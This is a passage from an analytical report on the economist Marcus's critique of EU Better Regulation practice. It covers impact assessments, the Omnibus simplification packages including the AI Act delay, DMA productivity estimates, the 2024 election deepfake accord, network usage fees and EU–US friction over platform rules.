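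Under "one in, one out", the Commission must offset a new law's administrative costs, such as the cost of filling in reports, with savings elsewhere. Despite the name, it does not have to repeal a law for every one it proposes. Marcus objects that the programme leaves out most of a law's costs.

Suppose the Commission proposes a law that would cost firms €10 million a year in paperwork. Parliament and the Council add duties that raise this to €25 million, and firms also have to spend €200 million on new software and staff. The Commission still has to find only €10 million in savings. Marcus would make it offset the full €25 million. He accepts that it could rarely offset the €200 million as well, but he wants it to track that cost and, ideally, the law's economic benefits. Bucher and Golberg note that nobody tracks the savings, that they may not survive the legislative process, and that they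 often arrive so late that firms don't notice them.

The €15 million is missing because of the same gap that allowed lawmakers to add the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models without a comparable impact assessment. Marcus considers this a serious defect. He proposes writing an addendum to the assessment shortly before adoption to list the changes and update the expected costs.

The addendum might have little effect if it arrived after the negotiators had made their deal. Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, who reported on the Single Market in 2024, wants the Commission to build cost estimates in modules so that negotiators can update them as they go. This would partly solve the problem. Marcus supports the idea, although it would take a lot of work and add to a system that is already struggling. According to Bucher and Golberg, assessments easily run to hundreds of pages,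 and the Commission's own scrutiny board gives about 40% of them a negative opinion.

Many proposals have no impact assessment to update. Marcus reports that the Commission submitted 55% of its proposals without one in 2010–2013 and 54% in 2015–2018. Some of these omissions were justified, but in 2015 the Commission gave no good reason for 42% of them. For real emergencies, he suggests a quick review after adoption instead.

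Marcus is more critical of how the EU evaluates laws already in force. The Commission often fails to check whether its laws work, and when it does check, it is judging its own work. His example is the EU's parcel delivery law, which was meant to lower the price of sending parcels across borders. Those prices have risen relative to domestic ones, and the EU has made no real effort to fix the problem. He would have an independent body do the evaluations, perhaps the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, though it would need many more staff. Bucher also wants outsiders to do the evaluations, as does Golberg, who used to run Better Regulation inside the Commission.

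### Omnibus I

Von der Leyen's second Commission promised to simplify EU law and comply fully with Better Regulation, which encouraged Marcus at first. Then, in February 2025, the Commission proposed Omnibus I, which would amend three sustainability laws. One requires companies to report on their environmental and social impact, another requires large companies to look for abuses in their supply chains, and the third defines which economic activities count as green.

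Marcus and Apostolos Thomadakis, a colleague at CEPS, reviewed the proposal for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. The Commission had justified it partly by the need to remove duplicate reporting. But *Reporting Obligations* (Marcus and Thomadakis, 2025) found no explicit overlap between the reporting duties in the first two laws, and the Commission's own financial services department confirmed this. The burden on companies came from the combined effect of the laws, because the same staff and data systems have to serve all three.

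The Commission had published no impact assessment. It estimated the savings from exempting companies but ignored the benefits that would be lost, even though it had studied some of those benefits a few years earlier. It also proposed measures it had argued against in earlier assessments, without explaining why.

Even so, Marcus and Thomadakis thought the general direction was probably right. The reporting law may have gone too far, because unlisted medium-sized companies made up 77% of the firms identified in the Commission's 2021 figures but only 10.5% of those firms' turnover. Marcus and Thomadakis asked the Commission to provide at least a short impact assessment and then reconsider the proposal. They also suggested guidance that would let companies use the same checks to comply with more than one law. In the July 2025 dataset, Zenner and colleagues concluded that simplification is difficult.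 They called large parts of Omnibus I unconvincing and complained that the flow of new laws showed no sign of slowing.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, largely confirmed the criticism of the procedure. In November 2025 she found that shortcomings in how the Commission had prepared Omnibus I and other urgent proposals, on migration and farming, together amounted to maladministration. For Omnibus I, the Commission had given its own departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026). She did not decide whether the proposals were good policy.

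CEPS's *The European Commission is neglecting evidence-based law-making* (2026) used the finding to argue that hasty changes may replace old errors with new ones. It refers to "our own study of Omnibus I", but this does not establish that Marcus helped write the commentary, because Thomadakis has also written about simplification by himself.

The Commission replied that it had objective reasons to act quickly and needs discretion to do so. It promised to record and explain future exceptions. In April 2026 it listed the factors that can make a proposal urgent, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". That factor could cover almost anything the Commission's leaders want to do quickly. The new rules also allow a lighter assessment for "targeted initiatives" that do not significantly alter a law's objectives. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal blog, points out that the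 Commission itself decides which proposals qualify.

### Too little deregulation, or too much?

Industry groups want to go further than Marcus. In *Winning the Tech Race* (2024), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's main European lobby, calls for the EU to cut rules first and then simplify what is left. It argues that Europe is falling behind in seven of eight critical technologies and that regulation is an extra hurdle. Guinea and Sharma, in *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*, criticise even Draghi for failing to connect overregulation with Europe's weak digital sector.

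People who hold this view could fairly object that Marcus's remedies slow down everything, including the removal of bad rules, and that firms keep paying to comply with them while the Commission writes its assessments. Marcus has a partial answer in the "stop the clock" part of Omnibus I, which delayed some duties. He and Thomadakis were glad that lawmakers approved it quickly, because failing to do so would probably have been much worse. A delay gives firms relief while the Commission does the analysis, and it is easier to reverse than a repeal.

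Others think that simplification mostly means weaker protection. More than 50 professors of European law warned that the Commission was turning exceptional shortcuts into standard practice, according to The Good Lobby's *Academics warn of back door move to institutionalise deregulation* (2026). They share Marcus's complaint about procedure. But Alberto Alemanno, The Good Lobby's founder, calls the simplification effort a calculated attempt at deregulation, whereas Marcus thinks the burden on firms is a real problem that the EU should solve.

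Marcus argues that simpler laws need not protect the public less. This is plausible when a law requires the same information twice, or when experience shows a cheaper way to reach the same goal. It is harder to maintain for Omnibus I, where he found little duplication to remove. Exempting a company from reporting saves money, but investors and the public lose the information. The savings may be worth that loss, but to judge this the Commission has to count the lost benefits, as Marcus demands.

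### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The same dispute reached the AI Act in November 2025, when the Commission proposed two digital omnibuses, one of which amends the Act. That omnibus became law in July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to apply. Duties for listed uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already under EU safety law start on 2 August 2028. The company whose program ranks job applicants therefore has another 16 months to comply, which delays the protections for applicants by the same period.

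There was a practical case for the delay. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament, Niestadt (2026) explained that member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, and that the technical standards and compliance tools were not ready. Without standards, a company would have had to guess what counted as adequate testing or oversight. But Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, urged the EU not to slow the regulation of high-risk systems, and The Good Lobby (2026) suggested that the changes may have made the rules even more complicated.

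Marcus doesn't appear to have published anything on this omnibus. His earlier work suggests he might accept the delay, since he supported stopping the clock on sustainability rules when the alternative was worse. He would probably object to the procedure, because the Commission skipped the impact assessment, as it did for all its 2025 omnibuses. Applying his approach to Omnibus I here would also mean asking what the EU lost by waiting and whether it will use the time to finish the standards. If it doesn't, the same problem will return in December 2027.

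The other proposal, on data, is closer to the pruning that Marcus recommends. It would repeal four laws and move parts of them into the Data Act, according to Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2026). But it would also amend the GDPR, which makes it much more controversial. Stan reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (July 2026) that industry found the Commission's simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. At one point the Parliament paused its talks on the proposal because its largest political group was divided, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation.

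The Commission is also preparing a "digital fitness check" of how its digital laws work together. It plans to adopt this in early 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's digital and AI omnibus*. Marcus has been asking for this kind of study, but it will come after the EU has rewritten part of the AI Act.

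## Platform rules, AI markets and the dispute with the United States

Marcus wants the EU to count a law's benefits as well as its costs. This is hard for platform rules because companies start paying to comply at once, while new competitors may take years to appear. The companies these rules restrict most are mostly American, so the EU also has to count possible retaliation from Washington as a cost.

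### Do platform rules raise or lower productivity?

Marcus wrote *The impact of EU online platform regulation on EU productivity* (2025) for the EUI with Rossi, Leonardo Mazzoni and Pier Luigi Parcu. The study goes beyond platform regulation to cover significant EU laws "relevant to the digital world" from the previous ten years. It weighs the gains and losses from older laws and considers what to expect from laws too new to have had observable effects. It also examines whether the EU's attempts to reduce burdens have worked, and what the EU and its member states could still do.

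The study is labelled a preliminary assessment in its subtitle. According to *The impact of EU online platform regulation on productivity and innovation* (2025), the EUI's notice for a seminar on the study, data on the newest measures did not yet exist. The first gatekeepers had to comply with the DMA only from March 2024, ten months before the study came out, so any estimate of the DMA's effect on productivity at that point was mostly a forecast.

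Other forecasts disagree even about whether the effect is good or bad. ECIPE's *Economic Costs of Ex ante Regulations*, written before the EU adopted the DMA, put the cost of regulating online services in advance at about €85 billion of GDP and €101 billion of consumer welfare. WIK's *Digital Markets Act*, a study supporting the Commission's impact assessment, forecast a GDP gain of €43.7 billion to €174.5 billion between 2019 and 2029. WIK, whose consulting arm employed Marcus until 2015, also expected at least 136,000 new jobs from extra research and development. Relative to the EU's 2019 GDP of about €14 trillion, ECIPE's GDP loss is roughly 0.6% and WIK's gain is 0.3% to 1.2%.

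Both results depend heavily on their assumptions. ECIPE extrapolates from telecoms, where regulators often control the price of access to physical networks. The DMA mostly restricts conduct, such as a platform ranking its own products first. It initially bound six companies, not the whole online sector, but a bad rule could still do widespread damage because so many businesses sell through those six. WIK's range is an estimate of what might happen if the platform economy reached its full potential, and the DMA may fall well short of that.

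The costs could reach ordinary businesses through advertising. Gatekeepers need a user's consent to combine personal data from different services, which makes advertisements harder to target. The trade group CCIA reports a professor's estimate that businesses could lose about 2% of their online sales as a result. Adding up these losses would exaggerate the loss to the economy, because some customers who never see one shop's advertisement will buy from another shop. The economy's loss would come from the extra money shops spend on finding customers and from purchases that nobody makes.

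*Rules That Empower*, from IEP@BU, Bocconi University's European policy institute, defends the DMA as a good balance between innovation and regulation because it treats large platforms differently from other firms. It recommends better enforcement and careful refinement of the current rules. Its defence concerns the law's design and does not rebut ECIPE's estimate, since even a well-designed law can have costs that exceed its benefits.

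Productivity also doesn't measure everything the DMA is meant to achieve. Suppose an app store cuts its commission from 30% to 20% for a developer with sales of €1 million. The developer gains €100,000 and the store loses the same amount. Productivity changes only if something else follows, for example if the developer invests the money in a better app. A Bruegel policy brief distinguishes effects on the total value a society produces from effects on who receives it, and criticises the Commission for usually acknowledging only the first when it presents deregulation.

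Better evidence would come from comparing businesses that depend on gatekeepers in the EU with similar businesses elsewhere, before and after March 2024. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues made a similar comparison for the GDPR in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), using seven years of data from a global cloud-computing provider. Their difference-in-differences design subtracts the change among unaffected firms from the change among affected ones, so that a worldwide trend isn't mistaken for an effect of the law. For the DMA, researchers would need figures on commissions, advertising costs, prices and the number of new rivals. If costs rose in the EU relative to elsewhere and few rivals appeared, that would support ECIPE's pessimism, while lower commissions and more new firms would support WIK and the Bocconi report. Such a study would still be difficult because gatekeepers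 may change their products worldwide in response to the DMA, which would leave no unaffected group.

CERRE (2025) criticises the Commission's DSA impact assessment for weak economic analysis, especially of compliance costs and long-term effects on innovation. Allen adds in *Improving Regulation-Making* that the assessment compared three increasingly ambitious packages, the last of which contained most of the other two. This overlap made it hard to consider a real alternative.

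Allen's paper came out of a project in which Marcus represented CEPS, and Apple helped pay to bring the think tanks together. The views are Allen's alone, and there is no sign that Apple paid Marcus. But the connection is relevant to Marcus's work on platform rules because Apple is a DMA gatekeeper.

### Generative AI under the DMA

The DMA's list of core platform services includes search engines and virtual assistants but no separate category for generative AI. If people come to rely on a chatbot to choose their shops, hotels and news, businesses may depend on it as they now depend on search engines. The case for adding a category is that the EU could then act before one company controls the chatbot market, which is the purpose of setting rules in advance.

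The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research organisation, argues against this because AI is a range of technologies, not a single service. That is a good objection to a category called "AI", but a weaker one to a narrow category for general-purpose assistants. Some chatbots may already count as virtual assistants, which the DMA defines partly by whether they give access to other services. Counting a chatbot's business users is a harder problem. A hotel that buys advertisements on a search engine is clearly a business user, but a hotel that a chatbot recommends may have no relationship with the chatbot's owner.

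The Commission opened a consultation for its first review of the DMA on 3 July 2025. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission for Its First Review* (2025) shows that the list of core platform services was among the topics. The review alone cannot add a category, because that requires an amendment passed by Parliament and the Council. Marcus doesn't appear to have taken a position, and none of the works on his Bruegel page is about AI under the DMA.

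### The pledge against election deepfakes

Marcus has written about a voluntary alternative to platform rules, an accord that twenty technology companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The signatories included makers of AI tools, such as OpenAI and Stability AI, and companies that distribute content, such as Meta, TikTok and X. The accord covers convincing fakes of candidates and election officials, as well as false information about how to vote. The companies promised to assess the risks, detect fakes and help inform the public, but the accord has no means of enforcement.

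In Bruegel's *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), Marcus agreed with critics that the promises were vague and voluntary. He thought this was beside the point because nobody had a complete solution to election fakes, and even a perfect one would have come too late for the 2024 elections. He expected companies with experienced staff to do more of what they were already doing, and thought the others could at least share good practice and be open about their methods.

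One of those methods is the C2PA standard, which records where a picture or recording came from. Software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it cryptographically so that others can check who signed it. This helps a newspaper prove that its photograph is genuine. The standard is much less useful against forgers, because they can use tools that add no record and most genuine files have no record either.

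Free Press Action's *More empty promises in the face of alarming AI threats* dismissed such pledges as "just PR exercises" unless companies restored their election teams and enforced their own rules. Marcus's argument about timing reasonably answered this criticism in February 2024, but it did not excuse companies after that year's elections.

He was also arguing against mandatory *global* obligations. In the EU, the DSA already required the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, and the Commission recommended specific measures a month later, according to Brussels Signal's *European Commission publishes ‘disinformation’ guidelines for Big Tech* (2024). The accord therefore added most in countries without such a law and for companies outside the DSA's strictest tier, including many that make the tools for creating fakes.

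### Should platforms pay for networks?

European telecoms operators have long wanted large platforms to help pay for the networks that carry their traffic. They argue that households pay a flat monthly price while video traffic keeps growing. Marcus rejected much of this argument in *The economic impact of Internet traffic growth on network operators* (2014), which he wrote at WIK-Consult for Google, a company with a large stake in the question. According to a note on the cover, the study reflects only his views. His declarations of interests list no platform as a client, but they cover only later years.

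In his study, Marcus first disputes the claim that content companies use the internet for free. A small website pays a network to carry its data to and from the rest of the internet, a service called "transit". As a company grows, it may build its own network and agree with others to exchange traffic directly, usually without payment, which is called "peering". Netflix, for example, stopped using outside delivery firms and began placing its own storage servers inside broadband operators' networks, so that films travel a shorter distance. Marcus found that none of these arrangements necessarily amounted to free riding.

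He also argued that more traffic need not mean higher costs. An operator's usage-based cost per customer is roughly

traffic per customer × cost of carrying each unit of traffic

If traffic grows by 25% in a year while better equipment cuts the cost per unit of traffic by 30%, the cost per customer falls by 12.5%, because 1.25 × 0.70 = 0.875. Marcus concluded that the cost per customer was probably declining on fixed networks. It was probably rising on mobile networks, but mobile operators were also earning more revenue.

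Condorelli, Padilla and colleagues (2023) argue for payments in *Why TELCOs’ Fair Share Proposal Makes Economic Sense*, a paper hosted by the Spanish operator Telefónica. Their example is the Korean operator SK Broadband, which in September 2021 carried 1.2 trillion bits a second for Netflix customers watching *Squid Game* and other shows. This was 24 times as much as in May 2018, or growth of about 160% a year. If all of SK's traffic had grown that fast, its unit costs would have had to fall by about 61% a year to keep total costs steady. Netflix was only part of SK's traffic, so the example doesn't refute Marcus's findings about averages, but it shows how one popular service can strain a network even when average costs are under control.

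Even if each company pays for its own part of the route, that also leaves open who should pay for the last part, to the customer's home. A broadband operator serves both households and content companies, and could in principle charge either. Charging Netflix a fee might lower broadband bills, raise the price of Netflix or increase the operator's profit. The outcome depends mainly on how much competition each company faces.

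Marcus returned to the subject in May 2023, when he chaired the discussion announced in Bruegel's *Compensation between Content and Application Providers (CAPs) and network operators*. The questions included whether traffic was growing faster than in the past and whether the company that sends a film or the customer who requests it causes the traffic. The announcement does not include Marcus's answers, so the 2014 study remains his clearest signed position, though its cost data are more than a decade old.

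Policy has mostly gone the way he argued. The Commission's proposed Digital Networks Act of January 2026 contains no explicit duty to pay, according to the International Bar Association's *The Digital Network Act's innovations on level playing field and fair share*. TelecomTV's *EC's Digital Networks Act re-lights fair share fuse* quotes Virkkunen as saying that commercial dealings between operators and content companies generally work well. However, Nieminen's *From Fair Share to Ecosystem Cooperation* (2026) explains that the proposal would let either side ask for voluntary conciliation, with an opinion from the EU's telecoms regulators and a meeting run by the national one. Critics fear that this could introduce payments indirectly.

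Another reason for the EU to avoid a fee was its August 2025 joint trade statement with the United States, in which it confirmed that it would not adopt or maintain network usage fees.

### From cooperation with Washington to confrontation

A few years earlier, the two governments had been trying to agree on technology policy. In December 2022, the Commission and the US Council of Economic Advisers published a joint study of AI and work. It came from the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum set up in 2021 to repair relations after Donald Trump's first term. Bruegel's *A high-level view of the impact of AI on the workforce*, a March 2023 analysis listed among Marcus's works, argued that the study was valuable chiefly as a sign that the two governments' views might be converging.

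The joint study examined hiring and warehousing. AI can match applicants to jobs quickly, but it can also repeat biases in its training data while appearing neutral. In warehousing, value added had tended to rise faster than earnings in the United States and five European countries, perhaps partly because software lets employers monitor workers more closely. The study recommended retraining, regulators able to check AI systems, and support for AI that benefits workers. Bruegel's analysis called these recommendations sensible but incomplete. It described incentives as critical, because a company may gain more from replacing workers than from making them more productive. It also warned that the EU and the United States could end up with different rules on automated decisions and surveillance at work.

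The divergence soon became a trade dispute. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules affecting American technology companies. The White House said it would scrutinise the DMA and the DSA.

Critics of the DMA object that it singles out successful American companies. Five of the first six gatekeepers were American, and in April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the law. Critics of the DSA object that it threatens free speech, because a platform facing a large fine may remove lawful posts to be safe, and may do so worldwide if separate rules for Europe are too much trouble. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X. Later that month the US government imposed visa bans on four campaigners and Thierry Breton, a former commissioner closely associated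 with the DSA.

Defenders of the laws reply that the thresholds measure size and also cover the Chinese company ByteDance. American courts have found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, so concern about such companies is hardly just a European pretext for protectionism. X was fined for misleading verification badges, poor transparency about advertising and obstacles to researchers, not for leaving particular posts online. This weakens the claim that the DSA is mainly a tool of censorship, though other platforms may still remove too much out of caution. The defenders also fear that dropping a law under threat of tariffs will invite more threats. The EU has to weigh that risk against the damage that tariffs could do to exporters who have nothing to do with digital markets.

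In the July 2025 edition of their dataset, Zenner, Marcus and Sekut expected fewer new platform rules, partly because relations with Washington had changed. They did not recommend this outcome or address the enforcement of existing laws. A brief search found no later text in which Marcus says whether the EU should give way to Washington. His latest related work is a paper with Artur Bogucki of CEPS on laws that require internet companies to block websites. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Upcoming Events*, the paper treats the danger to free expression as a drawback within Europe, along with the blocking of lawful sites and burdens on service providers.

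By early December 2026, the AI Act was likely to be the next cause of friction, since OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies the Commission might soon investigate under it, are both American.
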